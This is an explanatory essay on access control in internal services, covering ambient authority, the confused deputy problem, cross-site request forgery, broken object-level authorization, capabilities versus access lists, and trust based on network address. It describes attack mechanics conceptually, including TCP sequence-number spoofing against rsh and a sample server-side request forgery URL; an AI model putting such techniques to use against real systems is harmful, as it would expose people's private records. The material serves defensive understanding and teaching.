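# Ambient authority and implicit trust between internal services, and why an authenticated request is not an authorized one

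## Authentication, authorization and ambient authority

Access control determines which people and programs may read, change or run which things in a computer system. It involves authentication, which establishes who sent a request, and authorization, which decides whether that sender may perform the requested action on the particular file or record. Engineers tend to blur the two, especially inside organizations, where many programs ("internal services") call one another over a private network. They often verify the caller's identity with some care and then grant whatever it requests. This does little harm while every program acts only for itself. It becomes a security fault when a program with broad permissions relays requests from people with narrower ones, and the same fault now appears in systems where a language model makes the requests.

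In a hypothetical company of 400 people, staff use a website, the expenses portal, to claim back travel costs and look up their pay. The portal stores no pay data, so it requests it from an internal payroll service, which keeps one record for each employee. Ana, an employee, is allowed to read only her own record. The portal serves every employee, so its account on the payroll service is allowed to read all 400.

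### Principals and credentials

Saltzer and Schroeder set down much of the field's vocabulary in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Its glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. Ana is a principal, and so is the portal, since an administrator can assign permissions to a program as well as to a person. To authorize, in the glossary, is to grant a principal access to certain information. Engineers now also use "authorization" for the decision a service makes when a request arrives. Most of the problems arise in that decision, because a service may apply the wrong principal's permissions to a request even if an administrator granted every permission sensibly.

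*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes an idealized system of processes (running programs) that communicate only by messages. The system puts the sender's number at the front of each message, and the sender cannot alter it. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The receiver can authenticate the message just by checking the first number, but that number doesn't show whether process 6389 should be sending 31, 45 and 9. Whoever writes the receiving program has to supply a separate rule to decide that.

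Programs in modern systems usually identify themselves through a service account, an identity with permissions that belongs to a program rather than a person. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an application that signs in with a service account can access everything the account can. Google Cloud warns that service accounts often have more access than other principals, and that they tend to gain permissions as developers add features, while people forget to revoke the ones the program no longer needs. Some Google Cloud services create a default service account that, depending on the customer's settings, automatically receives a role allowing it to read and modify everything in the project.

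A program commonly shows which account it is using by attaching a bearer token to its requests, a credential that works for whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the standard for using such tokens on the web, defines the bearer as any party in possession of the token, so an application that receives another's token can use it in the same way. Strictly speaking, a valid token shows only that the caller has it. The payroll service's engineers take it as proof that the caller is the portal, which is reasonable as long as nobody has leaked it. Certificates and signed tokens that prove which program is calling, known as workload identity, are stronger evidence that the caller is the portal, but they provide no information about Ana.

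### The access matrix

Lampson's paper also contains the standard picture of permissions, the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, meaning a user or program that can have its own set of permissions (Lampson's word was "domain"). Each column stands for an object that needs protection, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what the subject may do to the object: "read", "write" and so on. When a program tries to read a file, the file-handling code looks up the cell and refuses if "read" is missing. For the payroll company, leaving aside the staff who run payroll, the matrix begins like this:

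| | Ana's record | Ben's record | 398 other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | read | | |
| Ben | | read | |
| Portal's service account | read | read | read |

With a row for each employee and one for the portal, the full matrix has 401 rows and 400 columns, or 160,400 cells. Only 800 are filled, one for each employee and 400 for the portal. Lampson observed that access matrices are sparse, so storing the whole grid is impractical, and he described two ways to store only the filled cells.

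One way to store an access matrix is to keep each column with its object, as an access control list. The list on Ana's record would have two entries, Ana and the portal. The other way is to give each subject its own row, as a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. Ana would hold one capability and the portal would hold 400. An access control list makes it easy to find who can read a given record, and a list of capabilities makes it easy to find everything a given subject can reach.

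Most organizations rely on access control lists. Somebody has to keep the names on these lists up to date, so administrators prefer subjects that seldom change. Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that such systems therefore group running programs under broad principals such as user accounts. An administrator can create a separate account for one program, but this still does not separate one running instance from another, so the portal has one row regardless of who is using the browser.

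Every entry in the payroll matrix is correct. Ana should be able to read one record, and the portal, which serves 400 people, needs to read all of them. But the matrix doesn't specify which row applies when Ana clicks on something and the portal sends a request for her. The token identifies the portal, which leads to the portal's row. There is no row for "the portal, acting for Ana", and unless engineers add one or send Ana's identity with the request, the payroll service can check only the portal's permissions.

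### Ambient authority

Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The permission applies automatically because of who or where the caller is, and the request does not specify which permission it relies on. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone deemed worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. To open a file, a program calls `open()` with the file's name. The program does not choose a credential to present, and the call either succeeds or fails.

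Miller and Shapiro illustrate the idea in *Paradigm Regained* (also 2003) with two Unix commands that copy one file to another. In the first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, passes `cp` the two file names as text, and `cp` opens the files itself. Since the user might type any names, `cp` has to run with permission to read and write every file that the user can read and write. In the second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and hands them to `cat`, which needs no other authority to do the job. On an ordinary Unix machine, as Miller and Shapiro acknowledge, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority.

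The portal's call to the payroll service resembles `cp` in that it names a record, say number 217, and relies on permissions the portal always has. The portal attaches the same credential, its token, to every request, whether it is fetching Ana's record for Ana, fetching Ben's for Ben or adding up the whole payroll. The payroll service therefore cannot determine from the token which of the portal's 400 permissions a given request should be allowed to use.

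### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial bear on this arrangement. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder added that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they urged scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permissions may have changed since. Many of the systems that Lampson surveyed handle files this way. They check a program once, when it opens a file, and the program then uses a capability for every later access.

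Neither least privilege nor complete mediation clearly rules out the payroll arrangement. Least privilege depends on how the job is defined. The portal may well need all 400 records over a month, as one employee after another signs in, but it needs only one for Ana's request. An administrator who reviews the account once a year will see a program that uses all the access it has. Under complete mediation, the payroll service could check every call against the access matrix, find "read" in the portal's row each time, and still send Ana somebody else's salary, because it checked the wrong principal, the portal instead of Ana.

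Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. Permission is what a program or person may do to an object directly, while authority also includes what they can cause through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of it, Bob has authority to read the file although nobody gave him permission. Miller and Shapiro note that it is unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to minimize. A review of Ana's permissions would find one record and no problem, but her authority depends on what the portal will fetch for her.

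### One check or two

When a request for a record reaches the payroll service while Ana is using the portal, the service could check whether the caller is the portal and whether Ana may read the record. The company's engineers built it to check only that the caller is the portal.

The request might name any of 400 records, and Ana has the right to read only one of them. The payroll service checks only that the request comes from the portal, which is true whichever record it names, so it would also return any of the other 399. The same holds for each of her colleagues. Across the company, there are 159,600 pairings of an employee with somebody else's record, all of them empty cells in the matrix, and the payroll service blocks none of them.

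A carefully written portal would keep Ana from seeing those 399 salaries by taking the record number from her login and ignoring any other number her browser supplied. But then the portal's code is the only thing protecting those records, and a single mistake in it is enough to expose them. The portal is a deputy, a program that holds its own permissions and acts on requests from others. A deputy that misuses its permissions in this way is called a confused deputy, a name that comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler.

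Microsoft's `Files.Read.All` permission is a real example of the same gap between access to one record and access to all of them. An application that holds it as a delegated permission acts on behalf of a signed-in user and can read only the files that user can access. If the application holds it as an application permission, it acts without a user and can read every file in the organization.

### Why engineers build it this way

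Engineers have respectable reasons for checking only the portal. Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2002), in *Building Secure ASP.NET Applications*, a guide for web developers that Microsoft has since retired, worked through a case very close to Ana's. An HR database on a company intranet supplies employees' data through a web application, and the database does not know who the original caller is. The guide's name for the general pattern is the trusted subsystem model, and Meier and colleagues reported that the vast majority of internet applications and large intranet applications used it. Authorization does take place in this model, one step earlier. The web application authenticates its users, sorts them into roles such as manager and employee, and decides which operations each role may perform. The database relies on that work. (A role check has a weakness of its own, since it can establish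 that employees may use "view payslip" without settling whose payslip.)

The main argument for a shared service account was speed. Opening a database connection takes time, so a busy application keeps a pool of open connections and reuses them for different users. This works because every connection belongs to the same account. If each connection carried an employee's own identity, it could not be reused for anyone else, which, according to the guide, would significantly limit how many users the application could handle. A single account is also simpler to manage, because administrators list one principal on the back-end system instead of maintaining the right level of access for each user on each resource. It also improves security, because employees with no database access of their own cannot bypass the application and query the database directly.

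The alternative also had problems, at least in 2002. Most security software could not pass a user's identity on to another machine, with the notable exception of Kerberos, a network authentication system. On Windows 2000, a program that impersonated its users needed an unusually powerful operating-system privilege, which was awkward for a design meant to give finer control. Meier and colleagues acknowledged that the trusted subsystem had drawbacks too. An attacker who compromises the web application may gain broad access to the systems behind it, and the database can keep an audit trail of users only if the application passes along each user's name and the database accepts it without verification.

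Some jobs have no user whose permissions a service could check. The company's monthly pay run has to read all 400 records, and it may start at two in the morning with nobody signed in. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* recommends that a program act under its own identity for jobs like this, such as scheduled scripts and backups. It also tells developers never to do so where a user would normally sign in to manage their own resources. By that rule, the pay run should use a service account and Ana's request should not. If the portal uses one account for both, the access that the pay run needs once a month is available to every request from an employee's browser.

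## The confused deputy

The confused deputy takes its name from an accident at Tymshare, which rented computer time to many customers at once. Norm Hardy described the accident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and dated it to about eleven years earlier. He called his account "nearly true" because he had changed some inessential details. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does, through ambient authority.

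### The compiler at Tymshare

The program was a compiler, stored as the file (SYSX)FORT in a directory called SYSX. Customers started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`, and they could add the name of a file where the compiler would write debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers also wanted to know which features of the language people used. They made the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, and wrote that name into the compiler's code. To let the compiler write to the file, they gave it home files license, a permission to write to any file in its own directory, SYSX.

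SYSX also contained (SYSX)BILL, the file with the billing information. One customer learned this name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler sent the operating system a request to open that file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had home files license. The compiler then overwrote Tymshare's billing information with debugging output.

Nothing in this sequence malfunctioned. The customer was entitled to run the compiler and choose where the output went, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the operating system never checked the customer's rights.

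### Why the repairs failed

Hardy considered several ways to fix this by restricting the file names the compiler accepts, but each had problems. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the programmers had written the debugging code before a directory of that name existed, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Each check is a guess at the customer's permissions, which only the operating system has on record.

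The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it. In Hardy's analysis, it became wrong when they later gave the compiler home files license for an unrelated purpose. To notice the danger, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote to a file, and even then it was not clear what they should have changed.

Tymshare had also had trouble changing the operating system's general rules. Whenever it added a clause allowing some class of file access, it opened holes in programs that had been secure, and whenever it added a restriction, it broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

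Tymshare eventually added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of two sets of permissions to use for a request. The compiler could now open the statistics file under its own license and the debugging file under the customer's permissions. A customer who named (SYSX)BILL would get an error. This fixed the compiler, but some other applications needed more than two sets of permissions, and the system had kinds of authority that did not concern files. Nobody found an obvious way to generalize the call.

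Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler, which "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It got one set of permissions from the customer who ran it and another from its license. The programmers intended it to use the license for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but before the new system call they could not specify in a request which to use.

### The general condition

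The same fault can occur wherever a program acts for others. Suppose that a user *u* can send requests to a deputy *d*, which can reach a resource *r*. There is an opening for a confused deputy when three things are true:

- *u* has no right to use *r* in a certain way;
- *d* does have that right;
- *u* can influence what *d* requests, and the system that protects *r* checks only whether *d* has the right.

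At Tymshare, *u* was the customer, *d* the compiler and *r* the billing file. The condition can arise without anyone stealing a password or lying about who they are, so better authentication does not remove it. Cloud providers also use the term "confused deputy" for faults in services that act for many customers.

Whose permissions the system should have checked depended on the purpose of each request. The customer's permissions should have governed the debugging output, and the compiler's should have governed the statistics. Checking *u* instead of *d*, or requiring both to have the right, would have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because customers had no right to write to that file. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about a simplified version of the story, in which the compiler properly has the right to write to the billing file but uses it for the wrong purpose.

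In *ACLs Don't* (HP Laboratories, 2009), Tyler Close extended the complaint to access control lists in general, arguing that they cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed for the decision is lost when one principal passes a message to another. The claim is slightly too strong about outcomes, since a careful deputy can make the missing check itself, as the expenses portal might for Ana. But it is accurate about the system that holds the resource, which receives a request from *d* and has no record of *u*.

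### Cross-site request forgery

On the web, the deputy may be the user's browser. When Ana signs in to the expenses portal, the portal gives her browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies her session. The browser attaches the cookie to later requests to the portal, so Ana does not have to enter her password for each page.

Suppose the portal has a form for changing the bank account that receives Ana's travel money. While still signed in, she opens an attacker's page. The page contains a hidden copy of the form, with the attacker's account number filled in, and code that submits it. Because the request is going to the portal, her browser attaches her cookie. The portal finds a valid session and changes the account, even though the attacker never sees the cookie.

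This is cross-site request forgery. In a 2008 definition that Barth (2010) repeated, an attacker disrupts the integrity of a user's session with a website by injecting requests through the user's browser. Here *u* is the attacker's site, *d* is the browser and *r* is Ana's payment setting. The documentation of Waterken, a capability-based web server project, compares the browser to the Tymshare compiler. The browser acts for the user, with the user's passwords, and also for the websites whose pages it displays, and its requests do not show which of them it was acting for.

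Checking Ana's permissions would not stop the forged request, because she is allowed to change her own bank details. The check leaves out another principal, the site that wrote the request. Web developers usually address this by putting an unpredictable value in each form and rejecting any submission without it. The attacker's page cannot read the portal's forms, so it cannot supply the value. Browsers also restrict sending cookies with requests that start on other sites.

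### Broken object-level authorization

In broken object-level authorization, the signed-in user is the attacker and the web service is the deputy. The portal keeps employees' expense claims in its own database, and it shows one of Ana's at an address ending in `/claims/5012`. When her browser requests that address, the portal takes the number from it and runs a database query:

`SELECT * FROM claims WHERE id = 5012`

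The portal uses one database login for all employees, and that login can read every row. If Ana changes the address to end in `/claims/5013`, the portal runs the query with the new number and shows her Ben's hotel bill. The database checked that the portal may read the row, and the portal checked that Ana had signed in. The developers could fix this by adding a condition to the query that the claim must belong to the signed-in employee, but they have to remember to include it in every query that fetches a claim, a receipt or anything else with an owner.

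Equixly (2023), a security vendor, summarizes the flaw as user A getting access to user B's data without authorization. Web developers long called it an insecure direct object reference. The newer name comes from lists of flaws in application programming interfaces (APIs), which programs use to exchange data. It distinguishes this flaw from one that lets a user reach an entire function that should be off limits. Ana is allowed to view claims, but not that particular claim.

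An attacker can often automate the substitution. Netrunsecurity reproduces a scenario from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. In it, a company hosts online shops and serves each shop's sales figures at an address containing the shop's name. Another part of the same API lists all the names, so a short script can put each name into the address and collect the sales figures of thousands of shops.

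### How common the web flaws are

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first, as the previous edition did. It reports that on average 3.73% of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in this category. The data come from security companies and other contributors, and cover more than 2.8 million applications. Contributors reported how many applications they tested and how many had each weakness at least once, so an application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as one with four.

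The category is much wider than the confused deputy. It includes cross-site request forgery, insecure direct object references and, since 2025, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker induces a server to send requests from inside a private network. It also includes weaknesses as general as "improper authorization". A columnist for heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* criticized the category for being so broad. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) traces how it grew. Insecure direct object references had their own entry for many years before OWASP merged them with an entry on unprotected web addresses.

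Even for the whole category, the 3.73% is hard to interpret. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), a blog post with the same title as OWASP's list, repeats OWASP's score table, where the maximum incidence is 20.15%. If one weakness alone affects a fifth of the applications tested for it, 3.73% is probably the average of separate rates for the 40 weaknesses, not the share of applications with at least one of them. The two could be very different. If 40 weaknesses each affected 3.73% of applications independently, about 78% of applications would have at least one. Real weaknesses tend to occur together, so 78% is only an illustration.

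OWASP has also stated that 100% of the applications tested had some form of broken access control, which Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* called "truly astounding". The statement may be an editing error, because the corresponding sentence in the 2021 edition said that 94% of applications had been tested for such flaws, whether or not any were found.

Broken object-level authorization could well be more common than these data suggest. OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically. An automated scanner can request claim 5013 while signed in as Ana, but it cannot detect that the portal should have refused unless someone has configured it with the information that the claim belongs to Ben.

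OWASP's separate list for APIs ranks broken object-level authorization first. The latest edition dates from 2023, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*. It gives no percentage for the flaw. *The Latest Trends in API Security*, from the vendor Mend.io, reports that the list rates the flaw's prevalence as "widespread" and its exploitability as "easy". OWASP scores each of these factors from 1 to 3, according to Equixly, so "widespread" is a rating, not a count. The API project made no public call for data for its 2019 edition, and Shkedy (2022) announced its first, for the following edition, in *Call for Data*. Neither list gives the share of web services in which one user can fetch another's records.

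### Android applications in 2011

An older study of Android phones, *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011), did count potential deputies directly. It made use of Android's separate permissions for each application, which at that time the user approved when installing it. Applications can also send one another messages, so an application without permission to use the camera, for example, might message one that has it, which would then use the camera on the first application's behalf.

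Felt and colleagues examined 872 applications: the 16 core system applications in Android 2.2, and the 756 most popular free and 100 most popular paid applications in Google's store. They classed an application as at risk if it had permissions for sensitive resources and a component that could run in the background and be called by any other application. By this measure, 320 applications, or 37%, were at risk. Some of these might have checked their callers in ways the survey could not detect, but the researchers looked at 50 randomly chosen applications with public components and found only one that protected such a component by checking its callers.

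To find actual flaws in the 11 at-risk system applications, the researchers wrote a tool that searched their code for paths from a public component to a restricted system function. They then tried to exploit the paths it found, and succeeded with 15 vulnerabilities in five applications. The Settings application, for example, had a component that turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when the user pressed a button, but any other application could trigger it by sending the same message. The Desk Clock application accepted a request for an alarm with no end time, and would then sound and vibrate until the user shut it down.

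The tool missed some kinds of path, so those applications may well have had more than 15 vulnerabilities. The researchers did not attack the free and paid applications, so the study has no comparable count for them. Android's developers confirmed and fixed several of the flaws. The figures describe a version of Android that is now very old, and they are mainly useful as evidence that programmers at a large company, working on the operating system's own applications, repeatedly built deputies that did not check their callers.

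Felt and colleagues also proposed a defence, IPC Inspection, in which the operating system reduces an application's permissions after it receives a message from an application with fewer permissions. It blocked all the attacks they had found, but it also blocks deputies that are meant to do something their callers cannot. They expected that some applications would have to request additional permissions. A strict version of the rule would have protected the billing file at Tymshare, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics.

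### Joining the name to the right

Hardy drew a different lesson, as the paper's subtitle makes clear: "or why capabilities might have been invented". To write debugging output, the compiler needed a file's name and permission to write to it. In Tymshare's system, the name came from the customer and the permission came from the license, whereas a capability supplies both together.

With capabilities, Tymshare's staff would install the compiler with one capability, for writing to the statistics file, and no license over the rest of SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would still type a file name, but the compiler would never receive it. Instead, a program acting for the customer would open the file, using only the customer's permissions, and pass the resulting capability to the compiler. The compiler would write debugging output through that capability and statistics through the one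 it already had.

If the customer types (SYSX)BILL, the attempt to open the file fails before the compiler is involved. If the customer has the right to write to a file in SYSX, the request succeeds, whereas the simpler repairs would have broken this case. New files in the directory require no change to the compiler. A program that needs five kinds of authority can hold five capabilities, which avoids the limit of the hat-switching call.

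Ordinary Unix systems can do much of this. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, rebuilds the example with file descriptors, the numbered handles that Unix gives a program for each file it has open. A small launcher opens the debugging file, as the shell does for `cat`, and passes the handle to the compiler, perhaps as number 3, and the compiler writes to that number. A program cannot get access to a new file by guessing a number, because it gets handles only by inheriting them or receiving them from another program.

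Miller and colleagues separate two properties that make the design work. One is the absence of ambient authority, which makes it possible to avoid confusion but does not guarantee it. They compare the compiler to someone with a ring of keys, one for billing and others from customers. The compiler is safe if it keeps track of what each key is for, but a customer can confuse it again if it tries every key until the door opens.

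The stronger property is that nobody can name a resource without having the right to use it. A customer who can refer to the billing file must already have permission to use it, so the customer gains nothing by passing the reference to the compiler. A rough equivalent on the web is the sharing link, an address that contains a long random string and opens a document for whoever has it. Ana could not turn a link to her claim into a link to Ben's by adding one to it. However, sharing links are bearer credentials, so anybody who obtained Ben's link could use it.

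### Whether access lists and capabilities are equivalent

The access matrix seems to rule out such an advantage, since its columns and rows record the same permissions. Many computer scientists therefore regarded access control lists and capabilities as equivalent. Miller and colleagues called this belief the Equivalence Myth and, as evidence that people had held it, got the security researcher David Wagner to say on record that he had believed it.

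They reply that the matrix shows only who may do what at one moment, and leaves out how permissions change and how programs refer to things. Under access control lists, a program refers to a file by something separate from the permission, usually a file name, and it can pass that name to a deputy whether or not it has any right to the file. A capability can serve as both the name and the permission, which an access control list cannot do even if it contains the same permissions.

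Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, turned this informal argument into a proof. They defined a small programming language in which each piece of code runs with the authority of some principal, and gave it two alternative sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks the principal's authority whenever code writes to a memory location. Under the capability rules, the system prevents code from obtaining a write reference to any location where its principal may not write.

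Both sets of rules stop a principal's code from writing directly to a location without permission. The access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, as well as some that the capability rules forbid. Suppose a principal may write to location *r*₁ but not to *r*₂, and its code stores a reference to *r*₂ in *r*₁. The access-control rules permit this because the code has not written to *r*₂. The capability rules stop the program because the code should never have had the reference.

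This matters when a deputy reads *r*₁. Under the access-control rules, a customer can leave a reference to the billing file in the place where the compiler looks for its output destination. The customer cannot use the reference, but the compiler can. Under the capability rules, the customer never obtains the reference, so the customer cannot leave it there.

Chander, Dean and Mitchell published a proof in 2001 that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. According to Rajani and colleagues, the proof treats capabilities as rows of the matrix and omits the requirement that a reference always carries the right to use it. The two results are compatible, and together they show that access lists and capabilities differ when the system prevents a program from having a name without the right that goes with it.

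### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Rajani and colleagues also asked whether capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack. To answer this, they defined a program as free of such attacks if at least one of two conditions holds for each memory location the attacker wants to change. Either the attacker has no influence on the location, because it ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker runs, or the attacker does not need a deputy, because the attacker could have written the resulting value there directly.

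Capabilities prevent the attack on the compiler, in which the attacker supplies the reference that the deputy writes to. The researchers call this explicit designation. They then constructed three attacks in which the deputy already has the reference and the attacker influences what it writes:

- The deputy copies a value from a location that the attacker controls to one that the attacker cannot write to. If the attacker stores 42, the protected location ends up containing 42. The researchers compare this to SQL injection, in which text that a user types into a website alters a database command.
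- The deputy writes either 41 or 42 to the protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. The attacker supplies neither number but determines which one the deputy writes.
- The deputy writes to whichever location a stored reference points to. The reference was in memory from the start and happens to point to a protected location, and the attacker again supplies the value.

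As an alternative, the researchers considered provenance tracking. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks a deputy from writing values with low-trust labels to protected locations. They compared a lower-overhead version, which tracks only the copying of values, with a full version that also tracks how "if" conditions and loops affect them.

| What the attacker does | Capabilities | Tracking of copied values | Full tracking |
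|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the reference to write to | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Supplies the value | not stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Determines which branch the deputy takes | not stopped | not stopped | stopped |
| Supplies the value for a reference already in memory | not stopped | stopped | stopped |

Full tracking requires the system to label everything, and it halted two of the five harmless programs that Rajani and colleagues tried. Capabilities can also prevent every attack, but only if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a reference to anything sensitive. The researchers call this restriction extremely strong, and it would exclude the Tymshare compiler, which needs its own reference to the statistics file.

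How much this damages the case for capabilities depends on what counts as a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues had claimed only that capabilities prevent one common type of attack, in which a malicious party names a resource it is not supposed to access. They conceded that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. The three further attacks don't involve choosing a resource. They look more like failures to check input, and many engineers would classify them that way.

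The proof's definition is broad enough that it also covers some behaviour everyone wants. A customer who compiles a longer program should get a larger bill, so the customer influences a file that only the compiler may write to. Rajani and colleagues let a programmer exempt a section of the deputy's code from the definition by marking it as "endorsed". This is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which influences are acceptable, and may decide wrongly.

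I think capabilities work well against requests for the wrong object, which covers the compiler and broken object-level authorization. They protect much less when the deputy is supposed to be using the object and the danger is what an outsider gets it to write.

### Why mainstream systems kept access lists

Advocates of capabilities tend to blame a misunderstanding. In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a pure capability machine could not keep secret information from flowing to people without clearance. In his example, a low-clearance program, Alice, has a capability to write to a low-security file and stores that capability in the file itself. A high-clearance program, Bob, can read the file and so obtains the capability. Bob can then copy secrets into the file, where Alice can read them. Miller and colleagues answered that this attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they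 store data, and that nearly all capability systems keep the two apart.

They gave a similar answer to the objection that nobody can take a capability back. Alice can give Bob a capability to an intermediary that forwards his requests to the file, and later tell the intermediary to stop. Redell had described this method in 1974. Even so, later papers kept repeating both objections, and Miller wrote in a 2009 mailing-list message that the history of misunderstanding was a crucial part of how academia came to dismiss capabilities. The confused deputy itself received little attention. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, rejected Close's *ACLs Don't*. A decade later Miller, in *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019), remarked that most formal models of access control could not even express the problem, and knew of no automated system for finding likely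 cases. (The path-finding tool for Android was arguably one, for a special case.)

This explanation comes from the side that lost the argument, and it accounts better for what academics studied than for what companies sold. There were also practical objections to capabilities. Lecture slides from Pomona College list eliminating confused deputy problems as an advantage, and the review of permissions, revocation, delegation and privacy as possible disadvantages. Slides from Purdue University include the questions of how one user would share files with another and whether the roles of programmers and administrators would become mixed. Revocation has a known solution, but somebody has to set up the intermediary in advance. Reviewing permissions is difficult for an organization that has to show an auditor who can read its payroll. An administrator has to find out which programs hold a reference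 to each record and which others they could pass it to, instead of reading a list on the record.

Compatibility probably mattered at least as much. People type file names, save them in settings and send them to colleagues, and programs written for Unix or Windows expect to receive names as text. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained, and concluded that capabilities had to be the foundation. For a company with existing customers, that would have meant replacing the operating system and rewriting much of the software that ran on it. Hardy reported that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists and performed excellently, but gave no measurements. Hardy also worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability system KeyKOS.

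Mainstream systems have instead extended their access lists. Heiser (2025), in *Object Capabilities*, describes the traditional Unix permission bits as a compressed access control list and notes that Linux and BSD now also offer full ones. Capabilities remain in parts of these systems. A Unix file descriptor is very nearly a capability, but a program usually gets one by passing a file name to `open()`, which relies on ambient authority. Some designers of AI agents have taken up the idea of capabilities again.

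## Trust based on network location

An access control list requires a way to identify callers. On early networks, the most convenient identifier was the calling machine's address, because every message already carried one. Programmers who accepted the address as proof of identity made network location a credential, and many internal services still treat it as one.

### From trusted hosts to firewalls

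Berkeley Unix came with remote-login tools called the r-utilities. `rlogin` opened a session on another machine, and `rsh` ran a single command there. A user called Billy could list other machines in a file named `.rhosts`, and anyone logged in as `billy` on one of those machines could then use his account without a password.

Margolin's Usenet reply *How safe is rlogin protocol?* explained why people considered this acceptable. The receiving program accepted connections only from ports 512 to 1023, and Unix reserved those ports for the superuser, the machine's administrator. `rlogin` ran with the superuser's rights and always gave the user's real name, so Billy was fairly safe if he listed only Unix machines whose superusers he trusted. But a personal computer on the same network had no such restrictions, and whoever controlled it could send messages under a trusted machine's address.

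Unlike the expenses portal's calls to the payroll service, `rlogin` sent the user's name. But the receiving machine's only evidence that the name was true was the sending machine's address.

Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories criticized the practice in *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (1989). The paper describes an attack, discovered by Robert Morris, that let an outsider run commands through `rsh` without receiving a reply. A TCP connection begins with three messages. The client sends a starting number, the server acknowledges it and sends its own, and the client repeats the server's number back. An attacker who forges a trusted machine's address never sees the server's number, because the server sends it to the trusted machine. However, Berkeley's software raised the number by a fixed amount each second, and by half that amount for each new connection. The attacker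 could open an ordinary connection, note the number, work out the next one and send the forged acknowledgement, followed by a command.

Bellovin calculated that the faster counter in the TCP specification, which advances 250,000 times a second, would not have prevented this. An attacker who could predict the network delay to within 10 milliseconds would have about 2,500 numbers to try. At five seconds a try, the attack would have a reasonable chance of working in about two hours and would almost certainly work within a day.

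About fifteen years later, Bellovin reprinted the paper with a commentary, *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*. He wrote that sequence number attacks had received little attention elsewhere until Kevin Mitnick used one against the researcher Tsutomu Shimomura. Bellovin attributed the underlying mistake to assuming that TCP's sequence numbers had security properties that the protocol's designers had never promised.

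In the 1989 paper, Bellovin also suggested that the gateway between a local network and the outside should reject any external message with an inside source address. Such gateways became known as firewalls. They made inside addresses harder to forge, which made it more tempting to trust those addresses. If outsiders cannot reach the payroll service, a password on it may seem unnecessary. Bellovin noted that the filter fails when an organization has two trusted networks joined by a backbone it shares with others. The filter also does not stop a machine inside the network from sending a request on behalf of somebody outside.

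The same arrangement persists in modern data centres. Many companies now split an application into dozens or thousands of small programs, called microservices, and run them on Kubernetes, software that distributes them across a group of machines (a cluster) and connects them. By default, every program in the cluster can connect to every other. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) shows how this exposed Concourse, a system for building and testing software. Its central server kept command channels open to its worker machines on ports that only the server should have been able to use. Any program in the cluster could connect to those ports, and the researchers used them to start their own programs and edit running jobs.

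### Server-side request forgery

An outsider does not have to forge an inside address if a machine inside will send the request. Suppose the expenses portal lets employees paste a link to a hotel invoice, which the portal then downloads. Instead of a hotel's address, somebody pastes this:

`http://payroll.internal/records/218`

The firewall would block that request if it came from the internet, but the portal is inside the firewall. If the payroll service accepts any request from an internal address, it returns record 218, and the portal displays it as the invoice. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF). It is a confused deputy problem in which the portal is the deputy and its position on the network is the permission.

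The portal's developers could reject internal addresses, but they would have to anticipate many ways of writing one. An attacker can also register an ordinary-looking domain name that resolves to an internal address, or host a page that redirects to one. Hardy found the same weakness in the file-name checks he considered for the Tymshare compiler.

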